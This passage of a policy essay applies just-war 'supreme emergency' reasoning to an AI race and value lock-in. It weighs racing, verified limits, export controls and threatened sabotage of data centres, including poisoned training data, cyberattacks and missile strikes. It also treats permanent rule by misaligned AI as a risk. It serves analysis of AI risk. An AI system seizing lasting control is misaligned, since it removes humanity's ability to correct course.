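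One way to avoid this result would be to let only some countries use the exemption. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers a "neutral application" of the idea, which would make it available to enemies as well. Ordinary rules of war are neutral in this sense. For example, the ban on shooting prisoners applies to an aggressor's soldiers and to those defending against them. If supreme emergency were another such rule, it would be hard to deny it to China while allowing it to the United States. Waldron thinks Walzer was instead considering what happens when the stakes are so high that the conditions that make ordinary restraint workable have broken down. On that reading, the doctrine gives neither country a licence it could announce in advance.

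Rawls's answer is less neutral. He accepted the exemption for Britain's early bombing of German cities, but emphasised that Nazism threatened civilised life everywhere and the future of constitutional democracy. For him the exemption protects "well-ordered" societies, which include liberal democracies and what he called decent societies. Decent societies are not liberal, but they respect basic human rights, give their members some say in decisions and do not attack others. A government that is aggressive or violates basic human rights can't claim the exemption merely because its survival is in danger.

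Rawls's condition would favor the United States over China, whose treatment of the Uyghurs alone would probably disqualify its government. A democracy can use the condition to judge whether it has an excuse, but China's leaders would not accept a foreign philosopher's verdict on their regime. If they believed they faced permanent subjection, they would act on that belief whether or not they met the condition.

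The democracy also has to meet Rawls's condition. He would allow the bombing of cities only if leaders were sure that it would do substantial good. A gain like the 0.24 in the example would not qualify, because a small error in one estimate could turn it into a loss. A democracy can also stop being well-ordered. If an American president used an AI emergency to escape elections and courts, his government could lose its claim to the exemption. France, India and other democracies would then face a lawless state with the world's best AI, and by Rawls's reasoning they could have a better claim to an emergency than the United States did.

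## Judging whether emergency measures are timely and would lower the risk

A country with a good claim to an emergency could still act at the wrong time or do something that left everyone worse off. The argument's sixth premise assumes that it would do neither. For the premise to hold, the danger must be imminent, ordinary means must be unable to avert it, and emergency measures must make lock-in less likely without causing something as bad.

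### The last moment at which anyone could act

When nobody can reverse a harm, the deadline for acting is the last moment at which somebody could prevent it, which may come long before anyone suffers. A doctor treats someone bitten by a rabid dog straight away, even though symptoms may take months to appear, because hardly anyone survives once they do. Walzer requires the danger to be imminent, and a tyranny that might become permanent in 2060 does not look imminent in 2026. But a government that waited until a rival's robot police were on every street would meet that condition too late to prevent the tyranny.

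This is a reasonable correction to Walzer, but people also use it to justify preventive wars. Russell relied on it when he urged giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum before it had the bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and the two countries have not fought a nuclear war in the 60 years since. They may have been lucky, but missing the last chance to stop a rival did not lead to the disaster that American officials feared.

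With AI, it is hard to say when the last chance to prevent lock-in would be. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* why a regime could become stable gradually. It would not have to do all the work at once, its engineers could learn as they went, and its rulers could put off deciding exactly what to make permanent. The early steps might also have ordinary purposes. A government that set up central enforcement of its treaties and continuous checks on its most important AI systems might already have done most of the initial work needed for lock-in, while foreigners saw only sensible precautions. It could then become much more stable with little further effort.

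Writing for Forethought, MacAskill calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines the leaders of a world government who are very likely to keep power for 10 years. They use that time to make themselves very likely to keep it for another 20 years, then another 40, and so on. For this to last, their annual risk of losing power has to keep falling, as in the earlier example of a regime whose risk halved every 50 years.

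MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, and he thinks somebody could already pass it today. He thinks the American Founders may have passed it, if the United States goes on to build AI-enforced institutions on their ideas. In that case, the last chance to prevent an American lock-in may have been in the eighteenth century. People can't use a deadline to decide when to act if they can recognise it only centuries later.

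The chance of preventing lock-in therefore probably shrinks little by little. A government that waits gives up some of that chance but may learn whether the danger is real. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is heading for lock-in, that lock-in has a badness of 100, and that using a drastic countermeasure has a badness of 5. If the countermeasure would stop a real attempt 80% of the time, acting now has an expected gain of 10% × 80% × 100 − 5 = 3. If waiting a year would settle whether the danger was real but cut the success rate to 70%, the government would act only if it needed to, and the expected gain would be 10% × (70% × 100 − 5) = 6.5. Waiting is better unless it cuts the success rate below 35%. But this assumes that the year brings good evidence, and waiting would achieve nothing if a regime heading for lock-in looked like any other until it was too late.

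### An emergency that never ends

A government also has to know when to stop using emergency measures. Walzer's exemption for the bombing of German cities lasted about two years, but nuclear deterrence had no obvious end. Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, a commentary on Walzer's book, notes that Walzer condemned nuclear war but reluctantly accepted deterrence, which rested on a threat to kill millions of civilians. He quotes Walzer's explanation, "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it". Hendrickson writes that necessity seemed to be "a near permanent state of things" from the Second World War until about 1990.

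Hendrickson accepts that states can face real necessity, but he thinks the doctrine is bound to invite abuse because states tend to confuse their security with their survival. A rival's AI lead makes this mistake easy, because falling a few months behind could weaken a country's security without threatening its survival.

America's Catholic bishops tried to keep nuclear deterrence from becoming permanent. Their 1983 pastoral letter accepted it only on strict conditions, as a "transitional strategy" on the way to disarmament, according to Sagan's *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*. More than 40 years later, the nuclear powers still rely on deterrence.

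An emergency over lock-in could last indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if a society has some fixed chance each year of settling into a permanent state, it will almost certainly do so eventually. With a chance of 0.5% a year, the probability is 39% over a century and more than 99% over a thousand years. Stopping one rival in 2030 would not remove the danger in 2031, which might come from somebody else. The risks of the emergency measures would also add up the longer they stayed in place. A policy with a 1% annual chance of causing a war has a 2% chance of causing one within two years and a 33% chance within 40.

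A government can maintain a deterrent threat for decades without carrying it out, but racing without safety margins or repeatedly sabotaging a rival would cause harm or danger for as long as it continued. Anyone who proposes such measures as a response to an emergency should therefore say what would end the emergency, such as a working system of inspections. Otherwise they are proposing a permanent policy and should defend it as one.

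### Whether a race would defeat its own purpose

Some critics of racing to build superintelligence accept the assumptions that make a race look necessary. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

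An American lead would be decisive only if it allowed the United States to defeat China's nuclear deterrent. China would therefore have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep the project secret, but its data centres would be enormous, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might expect to win, but the race would then have to be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

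The assumptions also make it more likely that people will lose control of AI. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast improvement. Engineers would then have little time to learn how to control each new system, and losing control of a system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic. Even if engineers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it against their own country's democracy.

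Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their table prints the last two numbers in reverse, but their definition requires this order.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back earns it 10*p* points on average, and racing earns it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give both sides enough confidence to hold back.

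The numbers are only illustrative, and a leader who valued winning alone at 11 points instead of 2 would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is most persuasive against someone sure that a lead would be decisive. People who expect a lead to bring only wealth and influence have less reason to fear a race, but also less reason to call a rival's lead an emergency.

### Whether a lead would buy time for safety

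Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that the United States can "cash in" some of it to work on safety. MacAskill makes a similar case in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He suggests that a leading country could keep people involved in AI research to stop the research from moving too fast, and could avoid pooling its companies' existing chips. Pooling them would quickly make about three times as much computing power available for the largest training runs.

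*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner also assumes the United States would want to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and his co-authors see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which talks of "global AI dominance" but shows little concern for alignment.

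Another difficulty, which follows from Katzke and Futerman's argument, is that a lead large enough to allow a long pause might frighten China into attacking, while one that China would tolerate might be too small to allow any pause.

A bargain might avoid this. MacAskill suggests that China could let the United States go through the most dangerous period alone in return for verifiable promises to share the benefits and respect Chinese sovereignty. He argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. The average share is the same, but the last fifth of so much wealth matters far less than the risk of getting none. Under this plan, though, the time to work on safety would come from the agreement as well as the lead, and an all-out race would make America's promises harder to believe.

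### Permanent rule by misaligned AI

The illustrative comparison of racing and not racing left out war and accidents. The worst accident, permanently losing control of AI, would itself fit the definition of global value lock-in. MacAskill thinks the AI would then probably build a growing civilisation of its own. The AI's values would replace the many that people might otherwise have chosen.

In the comparison, an all-out American race reduced expected harm by 0.24, even though it weakened safeguards at home. Suppose permanent rule by misaligned AI has a badness of 100, the same as Chinese lock-in. The benefit then disappears if the race raises the chance of misaligned AI rule by 0.24 percentage points, or about one in 400.

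| Assumptions | Expected harm that the race prevents | Rise in the chance of misaligned AI rule that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Race weakens safeguards at home | 0.24 | 0.24 percentage points |
| Safeguards stay intact | 1.14 | 1.14 percentage points |
| Safeguards weaken, but a Chinese lead has a 30% chance of lock-in | 3.24 | 3.24 percentage points |

Nobody can estimate this risk to within a quarter of a percentage point, but a rise of 0.24 percentage points is large compared with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test. Hendrycks and colleagues report that he would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, and the rise is 800 times that. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more, just as the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the Soviet Union was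 worse than risking nuclear war. Compton rejected that reasoning even for a Nazi victory, which is Walzer's own standard for a supreme emergency. Katzke and Futerman quote his view that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

Katzke and Futerman also show how a state might persuade itself to take the gamble. In their example, the United States thinks building superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it accepts the 10% risk to avoid the 20% risk. But suppose its real fear is a permanent disaster, and that a Chinese project would have a 10% chance of losing control and, if it kept control, a 10% chance of lock-in. The risk from holding back is then 20% × (10% + 90% × 10%),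 or 3.8%, which is lower than the 10% risk from building. Racing looks safer in the example only because the United States counts any Chinese success as a complete disaster.

A race could also reduce the risk of misaligned AI by making it more likely that the more careful country leads. In the comparison, racing raises America's chance of leading from 60% to 75%. If an American lead has a 3% chance of ending in misaligned AI rule and a Chinese lead has a 5% chance, racing lowers the overall risk from 3.8% to 3.5%. But if the race also raises the American risk from 3% to 3.4%, the overall risk returns to 3.8%. Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to expect an increase. A race would leave less time for alignment research, take people away from it, and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

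Including the risk of misaligned AI rule can remove the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both governments know that each country that races adds half a percentage point to this risk. Without the added risk, the United States would gain 0.24 from racing alone and China 0.48, by their own estimates. The extra expected harm of 0.5 exceeds both gains, so neither would want to start.

### Whether an agreement would hold

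Agreements to hold back are vulnerable to cheating and suspicion. Hendrycks and his co-authors call a treaty without verification "toothless", because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. In Forethought's essay on improving the future, MacAskill adds that very fast progress makes cheating more tempting. If AI research ran at ten times its normal speed, a country that cheated for three months before anyone noticed would gain two and a half years' worth of normal progress.

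Katzke and Futerman reply by citing research on arms control. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms treaties are rare mainly because inspections that can prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that agreements are easiest when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the economy does not use it widely. AI in general meets neither condition. But with current methods, a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy could depend on superintelligence before it existed.

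They admit that verification would be harder if developers could train such a system across many small sites or with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware eventually. Verified limits on data centres might therefore work for only some years. Those years could still be valuable, especially if the limits began before AI research sped up too much for inspectors to keep pace.

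Governments have not exhausted options like this. Rendall and his co-authors say that China does not yet appear, at least in public, to be racing to superintelligence. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The United States could still tighten those controls before resorting to emergency measures.

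### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an alternative to both a race and a voluntary halt. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would not try to dominate others through AI because they would expect their rivals to sabotage the project.

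Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position because sabotage is fairly easy. A rival could start by spying, then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that it could use missiles. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

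If this worked, it would block the main route to worldwide lock-in for every country, including one's own. It would do much less to stop a regime from using ordinary AI to police its own people. Milder forms of sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run, might not need a supreme emergency to justify them, because they are hostile but do not attack civilians. A missile strike on a data centre, however, could kill people and start a war.

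Rendall and his co-authors doubt that the threat would work. They say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. Sabotage would also have to succeed repeatedly. If each attempt had a 70% chance of delaying a project by a year, the chance of five successes in a row would be only 17%.

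It is also hard to know when to attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that capability tests are imprecise. A government might overlook a dangerous project or attack a data centre that was only running a chatbot.

The threat could still lead to war. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and his co-authors think a state might take the same risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. So the threat might fail to deter slow progress but cause a catastrophe in a crisis.

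Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest ways to make the standoff safer. States could explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections. AI inspectors might report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. States that could agree on all this could probably also agree on some limits, and Hendrycks and his co-authors do aim for that. They write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", and they want states to use it to develop verification.

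### Less drastic measures

Export controls are the option most likely to affect lock-in within a rival's own country, since they limit how much AI it can run. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei credits controls on chips and chipmaking equipment with a large part of America's lead. He supports two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tightening them. The coalition he proposes would start with democracies but admit any country that met its standards, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. A rival could therefore escape the pressure peacefully by joining. But Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, so Chinese officials might see the coalition itself as the threat.

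MacAskill wants to prevent any single country from dominating, including the United States. In Forethought's essay, he notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential parts of the chip supply chain. New chip factories take a long time to build, so these countries would have considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They could increase it by building their own data centres and factories for the most advanced chips. A balance of power makes a single world ruler less likely, but it could make local tyrannies more secure, since no foreign army could remove a dictator if defence became much easier than attack.

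MacAskill also proposes giving new institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. MacAskill writes that the temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States, and he suggests similar terms for any project to build AGI.

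The expiry date could depend on how much computing AI systems had done instead of on the calendar, because if AI made society change ten times as fast, a 20-year term would cover 200 years of change at the old speed. But an expiry date only works if somebody can enforce it against whoever holds power on that date.

Early rules for space would address a different route to lock-in. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured a small part of it could outgrow all the others without fighting them. MacAskill proposes restrictions that would start only when, for example, the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. Another rule could require international agreement before anyone claimed resources outside the solar system. Governments might accept such rules now because they consider large-scale space settlement very unlikely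 within the next few decades. A future leading power could ignore the rules, but the others would have agreed in advance when to object, which would partly solve the problem of finding the last moment to act.

| Measure | Effect on worldwide lock-in by a rival | Effect on lock-in inside the rival's country | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-out race | Less likely if the race succeeds, but lock-in by one's own side or by misaligned AI becomes more likely | Little | Perhaps not |
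| Cyber-sabotage | Delays it | Little | Mostly |
| Missile strike on data centres | Delays it, at the risk of war | Little | No |
| Export controls and a coalition | Less likely | Somewhat less likely | Yes |
| Verified limits | Less likely for every country | Little, if weaker AI is enough for repression | Yes, unless machines enforce them permanently |
| Balance of power | Less likely | Perhaps more likely | Yes, unless defence becomes unbeatable |
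| Temporary institutions | Less likely if they replace permanent ones | Little | Yes, by design |
| Early rules for space | Closes one route | None | Yes |

### Keeping a way back

People who fear lock-in because it would stop people from correcting mistakes should judge their own remedies by the same standard. An irreversible measure needs a stronger case than a reversible one.

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would do 100 units of harm if it is. Either of two measures would halve the danger, for an expected benefit of 5. One measure is permanent and does 4 units of harm itself, so its net benefit is 1. The other is reversible. It also does 4 units of harm if the government keeps it, but only 1 if the government drops it after a year on learning that the danger was never real. Its expected harm is 10% × 4 + 90% × 1 = 1.3, so its net benefit is 3.7. The reversible measure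 would be as good as the permanent one even if it removed only 23% of the danger.

Doing nothing can be irreversible too. A government that refuses a chip sale today can approve it tomorrow, but it can't easily recall chips once they have been sold. Hendrycks and colleagues describe software updates that could make chips report their location and stop working if smugglers moved them, which would make a sale easier to reverse. Until chips have such features, refusing a sale is usually easier to correct than allowing one.

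A missile strike fails the test most clearly, because nobody can bring back the dead or be sure of stopping the war that follows. An all-out race is harder to judge. A government could call it off early on, but not after losing control of an AI system, and it might not notice when that happened. If the government planned to race only until the danger became too great, it would have to recognise the last safe moment to stop, which could be as hard to identify as the last moment to prevent lock-in.
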